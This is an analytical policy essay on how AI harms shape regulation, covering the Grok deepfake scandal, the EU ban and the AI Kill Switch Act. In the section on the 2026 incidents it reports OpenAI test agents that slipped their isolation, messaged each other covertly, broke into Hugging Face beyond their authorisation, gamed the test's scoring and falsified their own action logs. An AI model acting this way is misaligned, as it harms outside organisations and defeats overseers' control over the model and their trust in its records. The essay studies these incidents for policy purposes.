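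The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because developers have since produced specialised biology tools that make fewer of the errors that held participants back. People are also learning to use AI better. In the trial, 40 per cent of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot. If AI more than doubled a novice's chance of success, it would become the more likely explanation for that success. An effect of that size is already within the range for a typical task. However, products sold to the public normally have the filters that the researchers switched off.

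The trial also tested only beginners. Bruce Ivins, the man the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001, was an army microbiologist. An expert like him might gain more from AI than a novice because he could tell good advice from bad, or he might gain less because he would need less advice. Real cases provide little evidence on this so far, since AI's role in the alleged ricin plot that Gomez and colleagues examined remains unconfirmed.

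### Millions of images and one chatbot

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok replied in public with altered pictures of real people in bikinis or sexual poses. In nine days, it posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

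The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, produced a higher estimate. It examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made over eleven days and classed 12,995 (65 per cent) as sexualised. That implies a total of about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Around 23,000 appeared to show children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

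These totals are uncertain. The Center did not examine users' requests or establish who had consented, as Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes, so some of the 3 million images may have been of willing or imaginary people. Its estimate averages about 11,400 images an hour, which is higher than the peak of about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour that Gomez and colleagues cite from another organisation, AI Forensics. The two groups evidently counted different things, but there were many victims by either count.

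AI's involvement was clear without an investigation because Grok's own account had published the pictures, often directly below the request. A woman who recognised herself knew which product had made the image and which company ran it. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and tightened it further on 14 January. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation disgusting, and Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they would block Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). The British media regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission all opened investigations that month.

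Without Grok, some users might have turned to "nudification" apps, which do the same thing to any photograph and had been available for years. Gomez and colleagues argue that, for a single image, the question of what would have happened without Grok has no answer. But the question matters less here than in biology or cybersecurity, because the image itself was the harm and AI made it. If a user would otherwise have gone to a different app, that would do more to excuse Grok's owner than to excuse AI companies in general.

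### How far did the scandal cause the European ban?

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or any child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban covers systems intended to generate this material and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explained when negotiators reached a deal in May. So a general chatbot such as Grok can stay on the market if its owner adds adequate safeguards.

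The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) calls the ban "direct fallout from the Grok scandal", and the order of events largely supports this. The European Parliament announced in mid-January, as the controversy spread, that it would push for a ban (Eunews, 2026). The members leading the negotiations had left the ban out of their first draft, and other political groups took up the idea of adding it, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. Two committees approved it on 18 March by 101 votes to 9. European rules already made it illegal to produce or share such images without consent, but this was the first rule aimed at AI platforms themselves. Insurance Journal (2026) gives both Grok and the rapid improvement of image models as reasons for the change.

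The demand for a ban predated the scandal, however. Campaigners had waited several years for one, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, had sued in 2024 over pornographic fakes of herself. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the ban's architects, said it responded to the European Commission's weak tools and lack of determination, and did not mention Grok in the reasons Entrevue quotes.

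The Commission had already proposed amending the AI Act on 19 November 2025, about a month before users began flooding Grok with requests. Its main aims were to simplify the law and give companies more time to comply. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* describes the ban as part of a compromise over that package. In Kingdon's terms, the scandal supplied the problem and the politics while a suitable bill was already open for amendment. Without Grok, the EU might well have banned these systems eventually, but probably not in 2026. If the scandal had come a year earlier, supporters of the ban would have had to wait for another bill.

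The effect was narrow. In the package, legislators who were angry about one use of AI banned that use but also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators to enforce the AI Act. The ban followed a scandal about a famous product, but it will be hardest to enforce against little-known products, especially those run from outside Europe.

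### Does AI's role come to light too late?

Leicht expects that more serious kinds of misuse would not lead to rules on AI. In a catastrophic cyberattack, the public would first see blackouts and failing computers. Either AI or a talented criminal might have written a convincing fraudulent email, and investigators might need a long time to find out which. Meanwhile, governments would take the obvious step of tightening security at power companies. By the time anyone had established AI's role, the public would have moved on.

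He expects the same after an engineered pandemic. He points out that serious discussion of a possible laboratory origin for COVID-19 began only years after the outbreak. He also says that near misses rarely make the news, and that the first AI harm to become a political issue may be a lesser one, such as deepfakes. Politicians would then take positions on AI with that harm in mind, and might be harder to persuade when a more dangerous one arrived.

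The espionage campaign fits his prediction about the response but not his explanation for it. AI's role was public knowledge from the day of the announcement, yet Congress still discussed cybersecurity, so late attribution cannot be the reason. More likely, a committee responsible for cybersecurity already had cybersecurity bills, and no visible damage pushed its members towards anything else.

Attribution was early only because the developer had the evidence and chose to publish it. Even so, two months passed between detection and disclosure. An attack without casualties or enormous losses would also fall well below California's reporting threshold. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes requiring developers to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. That would help when attackers use a commercial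 service, but not when they run a model themselves.

There is also some evidence that governments can be moved to act without actual damage. In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI, after Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model could find thousands of weaknesses in important software. Bracy (2026), in *AI risks are here*, partly attributes renewed interest in regulation to Mythos. Mythos showed what an attacker might do, so nobody had to trace any damage back to it. The order also came after the Grok deepfake scandal, which suggests that such scandals need not exhaust politicians' interest in other AI risks, though the strongest reaction to Grok was in Europe.

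For biology, the problem may be worse than Leicht suggests. He assumes that investigators will eventually establish AI's role, and recommends spending more on finding it quickly. But the trial by Hong and colleagues implies that even if investigators recovered every conversation on the day of the attack, they might still not know whether AI had mattered. Governments would then have a strong reason to regulate pathogens rather than AI models, for example by making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers. Such a rule would leave the models unchanged, but it would help whether or not the attacker had used a chatbot, and Leicht allows that this kind of protection may be good AI policy.

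AI's role in causing harm is usually recognized late. The Grok scandal is the clearest exception, although Leicht was right that deepfakes would make headlines early. Regulators could act on AI directly because it had visibly produced the harmful images. In a cyberattack or an epidemic, AI contributes advice or code used along the way, and the damage looks the same whether or not AI supplied them. It also mattered that the victims included children. According to Bracy's report on the panel, Gill Whitehead of the University of Oxford said that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children", and parents could easily imagine their own child in one of these pictures.

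### Rating three kinds of misuse

| Kind of misuse | Diffuseness | Delay | Attributability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | usually low, since a few organisations bear most of the loss | hours for sabotage, months for espionage | AI's use is clear to a developer with records and doubtful to others; the attacker is often disputed |
| Biological attack | low for a poison; widespread for an epidemic, but with very heavy losses for those who die | days or weeks | the disease is identifiable, but the attacker may take years to find and AI's contribution may stay unknown |
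| Sexual deepfakes | moderate, with very many victims who each suffer a serious harm | hours or days | high for AI and for a public product such as Grok, lower for an anonymous app or user |

All three resemble sudden catastrophes in their timing. After a biological attack, which could be by far the deadliest, governments would also have the most trouble showing that AI was to blame.

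## What did the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 change?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and datasets for other developers. Because the agents carried out the attack and nobody had told them to, there was no question whether AI had made a difference. After most cyberattacks, investigators who suspect that AI was involved still have to show that it did.

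### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. Some found a way to leave messages for each other, and then a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, also took part.

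The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, went to OpenAI with one from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

Nobody died or was injured. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data and code. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models and datasets, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

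The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed were among those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored, rather than to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but their messages show that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

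### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. OpenAI staff then found Hugging Face login details in files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face about them on 20 July. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the logins because its attacker had used them, and its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), calls the discovery his favourite detail of the affair.

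Tracing the attack to its source took nine days. The link to AI was unusually strong. No human attacker was trying to get into Hugging Face on the agents' behalf, so the attack would not have happened without them, and the fraction attributable to AI is close to 100 per cent.

OpenAI could have known much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the damage and resumed testing three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI's public admission came eight weeks after the first observation in May.

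Most of the evidence about what the agents did and why was in OpenAI's records, and outsiders saw only what the company agreed to show them. METR's researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credit. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The review did not cover the agents' training or their later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. METR acknowledged that while drafting the report it had considered whether it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has argued for deeper access in future investigations, including to the training that might explain such behaviour.

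The records may not be reliable. METR found that agents had falsified part of the log of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These were small trials, and the agents were apparently trying to deceive the scoring program rather than people. An agent that falsified its log more skilfully could make an incident much harder to reconstruct.

Other incidents took longer to become public. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of such a delay occurs because a company hasn't noticed the incident and how much because it is reluctant to disclose it. Hugging Face had detected and announced the intrusion into its own systems, so OpenAI had less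 opportunity to overlook that incident or delay disclosing it.

### Had the agents gone rogue?

Many news reports said that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to that phrase and to "loss of human control". In remarks quoted by the news site Common Dreams, she argued that people were mistaking faulty reward functions (the rules that score a model's behaviour) for autonomy. She said the AI was working on a task it "was directed and given access to do".

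Some evidence supports her view. OpenAI found that a training run behind the research model had rewarded some complex forms of cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI had directed the agents to attack practice software, and Hugging Face was not part of the exercise. The agents often noted this in their written reasoning. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and Hugging Face as an unrelated outside service, but the attack continued. The breach therefore counts as a loss-of-control event whether or not the agents had anything resembling a motive.

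Khlaaf's objection matters more for deciding who should be held responsible for the damage. If poor scoring and weak isolation caused the breach, the company that chose them is responsible. Senator Josh Hawley took a similar view at a 30 September hearing titled "Rogue AI", where he suggested a rule of "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

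### What companies and governments did

The main steps, in order, were these:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 July | OpenAI stops the test, then all training and use of the research model | voluntary |
| 23 July | Two members of the House introduce the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | proposed |
| August | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks; Anthropic halts some cybersecurity tests | voluntary |
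| 16 September | One senator blocks a request to fast-track a different "kill switch" bill | proposed |
| late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models after another agent gets past its controls | voluntary |
| 25 September | The United States announces a channel with China for AI incidents | political commitment |
| 29 September | President Trump and six technology companies sign the White House Accord | voluntary |
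| 30 September | An official confirms that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies | existing legal powers, no new rule |

The companies' pauses were probably the biggest change, since a developer that stops training loses time to its rivals. But each company decided when to stop and could decide when to resume. OpenAI also said it was tightening security partly because of the capabilities of its next model, Astra, so the breach was not the only reason. The White House Accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but no court can enforce it.

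The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law and can compel companies to hand over documents. Its investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach cannot have prompted it.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a bill requiring anyone who sells an advanced AI model to be able to switch it off. He asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that the requirement might cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate never voted on the bill. Kennedy had already told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the November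 elections, and probably also in the short session after them.

A law had support in both parties. Ten of their House members cited the Hugging Face attack in a letter urging their leaders to act, according to Common Dreams. Even the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for the industry to slow down. However, Trump had written the same week as the letter that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats Senator Mark Warner's remark to the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Warner said this two months after the attack, so he evidently did not think it had been such a moment.

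By 1 December Congress had not passed a law on loss of control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced AI models, to require more incident reporting. The incidents had led to new bills and given legislators examples and witnesses, but they had not led to any new legal duties for companies.

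### Would the AI Kill Switch Act cover the breach?

The AI Kill Switch Act was drafted before its sponsors could have known about OpenAI's role in the breach. The posted text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement and eight before OpenAI's. In Kingdon's terms, the sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, had a solution ready when the problem arrived. They introduced the bill on 23 July and cited the breach as an example of the danger.

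U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to shut it down, and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order them to restrict the system or turn it off, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

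- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

All four count only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The Hugging Face breach began in a structured test, so the bill as introduced might not cover it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) treats this as an open question.

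A lawyer for the government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the test environment. The bill says that red-teaming takes place in "a controlled environment", which does not fit another company's servers. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the agents were working on ExploitGym throughout, and that the bill does not define "other structured testing". The research model is a further problem because OpenAI did not offer it to customers and earned nothing from it, though GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale. Legislators could settle this by adding that the exemption ends once a test affects anyone else's systems.

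The switch would have made little difference in July. OpenAI could stop the test and did so soon after it began investigating the 19 July alert. It had the same ability in June, but the staff on call did not think they needed to use it. The duty to report might help more with incidents that companies would otherwise keep quiet, if someone at the company has recognised what happened.

The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted a vote before the session ended in early January.

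### Why the breach did not lead to a treaty

Of the five conditions thought to make an international agreement more likely after a disaster, the breach clearly met only one, a known cause. AI has no established body like the IAEA that could have brought governments together and investigated the breach, so OpenAI invited a nonprofit to investigate. Nearly all the visible harm fell on one company, so foreign governments had few victims of their own to answer to. Some solutions were ready, but the most developed were national bills.

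Political incentives were mixed. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Senator Gary Peters also worried about falling behind. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate freely. If he is right, both governments have a reason to prevent loss-of-control incidents even while they compete.

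The channel with China was about the least the two governments could have agreed to. Like the hotline of 1963, it may help them avoid misreading an accident, but it does not limit what either side builds. They announced it after a summit that also dealt with trade, so its timing depended at least partly on the diplomatic schedule. Nearly five months after the breach at Hugging Face, the two countries with the most advanced AI had only promised to talk, whereas governments adopted a binding duty to report nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl.

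### Did data centres matter more to voters?

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the elections of 3 November. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC poll, apparently the same one, said the subject had weighed heavily.

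The poll grouped AI and data centres together, so it cannot show which of them people had in mind. A voter worried about AI agents would have given the same answer as one angry about an electricity bill. It also doesn't show which party people thought would do better.

The ballot measures are more specific, because they dealt with particular buildings or kinds of building. Crowell & Moring say that voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres. That is one firm's count, and such totals can vary with whether they include local tax and zoning questions, so the figure is mainly useful as a rough indication of scale. Officials usually need months to put a question on the ballot, so campaigners would have had to start organising many of these measures before the Hugging Face breach became known.

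Visible local harms from data centres therefore probably mobilised more people than the incidents did. People who live near a data centre may notice the noise or see their electricity bills rise. These harms are concentrated, appear quickly and are fairly easy to trace to a particular site and its owner. The breach, by contrast, harmed a company that most voters had probably never dealt with.

However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the number of local measures partly reflects what local voters have the power to decide. That includes whether a data centre gets planning permission, but not how OpenAI tests its models.

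Congress also seemed more willing to act on data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that mainly changes the rules for federal permits but would also protect electricity customers from costs that data centres create. Many senators may have supported it for the permit changes. Kennedy's bill failed on one objection under a different procedure, so the two results do not measure how many senators supported each idea.

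Restrictions on data centres would do little to prevent another breach. They govern where companies may build and who pays for the power, much as a flood wall protects one town without changing the climate. They could slow AI development only if so many places refused data centres that companies ran short of computing power. Some politicians are trying to connect opposition to data centres with the campaign to slow AI. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development.

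The breach's effect is easy to overstate, because other rules had nothing to do with it or the election. California and New York had passed their laws on advanced AI before the summer. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft its sponsors published in June. According to Lau and colleagues, the strongest push in Congress in November was over exports of AI chips to China, after a scandal involving the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

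### ChatGPT and Claude Mythos

Governments have also reacted to AI models that had not yet harmed anyone. A model's release can still be a focusing event, because Birkland's definition includes events that reveal the possibility of greater future harm. A release can be sudden, and the public and officials may learn of it at the same time.

ChatGPT influenced several binding rules in about a year. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and within a couple of months perhaps 100 million people had used it. Italy's data protection authority blocked it for about four weeks the following spring. China issued binding rules for generative AI services in July 2023. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. European legislators had been working on the AI Act since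 2021, and after ChatGPT they added duties for general-purpose models.

Claude Mythos Preview reached far fewer people, because Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations when it announced the model in the spring of 2026. Even without using it, officials and security specialists could see what its skill at finding software weaknesses might mean for banks or power companies.

Trump signed his executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI that June. The order came soon after the announcement and dealt with the danger that Mythos had demonstrated, so the two are probably linked, though this is an inference. Bracy's report attributes only part of the renewed interest in regulation to Mythos, which does not establish that the order depended on Mythos.

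The same month, the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This binding federal restriction on an AI developer came a month before the breach at Hugging Face. Export controls usually depend on what a product can do, so officials did not have to prove that the models had hurt anyone.

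After both ChatGPT and Mythos, presidents and agencies could act without Congress, but such measures may not last. Commerce's block was temporary, and Biden's order was in force for less than fifteen months. Officials who react to a demonstration also must rely partly on claims by a company that benefits from looking powerful. The breach gave them better evidence because it happened outside the laboratory and the victim detected it independently.

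### How loss-of-control events rate

Loss-of-control events like those of 2026 rate low on diffuseness because a few organisations bore almost all the harm. An agent that disabled a power grid would affect far more people, but some of them would still suffer very heavy losses.

The delay before the public learns of an incident is usually short. Hugging Face announced its breach five days after the break-in began, and OpenAI accepted responsibility five days after that. The delay can last months when the victim notices nothing and the developer either fails to understand its alerts or chooses not to publish what it knows.

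The Hugging Face breach was easier to attribute than almost any other AI harm so far. Investigators established that AI had done it, which models had taken part and which company was running them. Only the legal responsibility remains in dispute. Investigators could establish these facts because OpenAI had kept detailed records and admitted what they contained. If someone lost control of a freely available model running on their own computers, the victim might learn that an AI agent had attacked but never find out whose it was.

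## Can slow harm end in a sudden collapse, and can a catastrophe come without warning?

Sorting AI harms into slow and sudden ones leaves out two dangerous possibilities. A slow harm could weaken a society for years, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse that looks sudden to the public. A catastrophe could also come before any smaller disaster had persuaded governments to prepare for it.

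### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the slow build-up with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", short for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In her scenario, convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many people no longer express dissent.

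These harms make each other worse. Surveillance provokes resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance. The world economy has split into a Western and a Chinese bloc with separate technologies and currencies, so governments find it harder to cooperate.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash, and riots follow. People who have spent years reading disinformation do not trust the officials trying to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors in the unfamiliar conditions. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

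The trigger is a weak point in the scenario. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but the scenario's trigger is simultaneous blackouts on three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy one, so it doesn't show how much the earlier harms contributed. She also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic showed how fast a crisis can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Resistance of the kind Jedlička expects might also reverse some of the damage before any shock arrived.

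However, erosion could make later shocks more dangerous even if humanity would survive them.

### How erosion changes the odds

A simple invented model illustrates how large this effect could be. Suppose a society suffers one shock a year, and the sizes of the shocks follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so small shocks are common and large ones rare. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) mentions the same distribution as a simple case for the size of catastrophic losses. The probability that a shock exceeds size k is e^−k. A society that can withstand shocks up to size 5 therefore has a 0.7 per cent chance of failing each year. If erosion weakens it until it can withstand only shocks up to size 3, that chance rises to 5 per cent.

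| Largest shock the society withstands | Chance of failure per shock | Average time to failure | Share of failures due to erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (no erosion) | 0.7% | 148 years | none |
| 4 | 1.8% | 55 years | 63% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 20 years | 86% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 7 years | 95% |

The last column is the attributable fraction, which at size 3 is 1 − e^−5/e^−3, or 86 per cent. The shocks are the same in every row, but a society that has weakened from 5 to 3 fails about seven times as often. A few years without a failure would not show that a society is still strong, because the weakened society has a 77 per cent chance of getting through five years without failing, compared with 97 per cent for the strong one.

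An official inquiry into a failure would have good reason to blame the shock, because it happened on a known date and the society would not have failed without it. In 86 per cent of cases, the society would not have failed without the erosion either. But the erosion would have thousands of contributors, and probably nobody had measured the society's strength beforehand. After a blackout, for example, investigators would examine the power grid, and engineers would already know several ways to protect it.

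Suppose the inquiry led to measures that prevented half of all shocks. The weakened society would still fail once every 40 years on average, nearly four times as often as before the erosion. Restoring its original strength instead, without preventing any shocks, would reduce the rate to once every 148 years.

The size of the effect depends on the assumed distribution of shock sizes. If enormous shocks were more common, many failures would have happened even without erosion, so erosion would explain fewer of them. No single number measures a real society's strength, and Kasirzadeh leaves how to set critical thresholds to later research.

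Inquiries sometimes look beyond the immediate cause. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that had damaged the wing. But they were studying one agency, which had kept records and whose managers could change its practices. An inquiry into a blackout that turned into riots would have to explain a loss of trust across a country, and there would be no single organisation to reform.

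### The tragedy of the uncommons

Slow harms often give some warning. When people overuse a forest or a water supply, for example, prices may rise before it runs out, and markets or governments can respond. In a review of two books about catastrophe, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2005) pointed out that a rare, extreme event may give no such warning. He developed the idea in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016). The title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each has an incentive to overuse it.

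Wiener gives several reasons why people neglect the rarest and worst risks. One is what he calls the unavailability heuristic: people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can remember an example, and nobody has seen civilisation end. Another is "mass numbing", in which people's concern fails to keep pace with the number of possible victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says behavioural economists widely accept that people buy too little insurance against these risks.

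His other reason is underdeterrence. The threat of a lawsuit or an election defeat normally makes companies and politicians more careful, but it has little effect if the disaster would leave no courts or voters. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) argues that politicians have little incentive to consider exotic risks, because they are very unlikely to face scrutiny later for ignoring them.

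Legal liability becomes ineffective even for harms well short of extinction. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It would save money by skipping a $1 billion precaution that would eliminate the risk.

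Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay. This would give them a reason to watch each other, though a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt them all. The law professor Gabriel Weil would instead have courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident that could have been much worse, so that a company would pay for the risk while it still could. He admits that it is hard to measure the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* also acknowledges that companies might eliminate the small accidents that make them liable without doing much about the catastrophic risk. The public would then lose the warnings those accidents provide.

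People do not always neglect rare disasters. Wiener's review cites research showing that people sometimes exaggerate rare risks they particularly dread. Films about hostile machines may also have made an AI catastrophe easier to imagine than most events that have never happened.

Even people who take such risks seriously have trouble deciding which to prevent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) gives the basic rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In one of the books Wiener reviewed, the judge Richard Posner valued human extinction at a loss of at least $600 trillion, counting 12 billion present and future lives at $50,000 each. At that value, removing a one-in-a-million annual risk would be worth $600 million a year. But Wiener observes that the number of conceivable catastrophes grows without limit as their probabilities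 approach zero, and no government can pay to prevent them all. A precaution against one disaster can also cause another. For example, trying to deflect an asteroid might break it into pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth.

Wiener concludes that the best reason to act early is that people can't learn from experience when the first event may be the last. Carpenter and colleagues propose a partial substitute for experience. One team would write detailed stories of possible AI disasters, and insurance specialists would independently estimate how likely and costly each one would be. The US government already has insurers do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 it asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The method can't cover disasters that nobody thinks of.

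Leicht suggests that AI safety measures could themselves remove the warnings. If safeguards stopped amateurs from misusing AI, there might be few small attacks. The first successful attack would come from a determined group, perhaps using a stolen model, and might do enormous damage. This is plausible for biological weapons. It describes loss-of-control events less well so far, because the Hugging Face incident and others like it have served as warnings before any catastrophe.

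### Do warning shots work?

Many people expect governments to restrict AI only after a limited disaster, and some hope for one. Everyone sees a disaster at about the same time and knows that others have seen it too, which is rarely true of reports and speeches, so a politician who then proposes a strict rule can expect support. The conventions that followed Chernobyl support this view, though the record of floods and heatwaves is evidence against it.

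Some campaigners argue against waiting for a warning shot, because it may never come. They say an event serves as a warning only to people who already understand what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and know what to do next. If an AI system that controlled intensive-care machines killed several thousand patients, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the common cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

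Research on climate opinion supports these campaigners. Whether people linked extreme weather to climate change predicted their support for climate policies better than whether they had experienced such weather. But some events need little explanation, and people could object to Grok producing sexual images of children without having a theory about AI. Preparing the public probably matters most when AI's role is hard to see, as it would be in the hospitals.

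Leicht doubts that politicians would respond well once they were paying attention. He compares the first major AI shock to Germany's growing aggression in the early 1930s, which led France to speed up work on the Maginot Line. France designed these fortifications for an infantry assault like those of the First World War, and in 1940 German tanks went around them. Leicht fears that the first AI disaster will likewise lead to defences against the wrong danger, and that politicians will be slow to change them.

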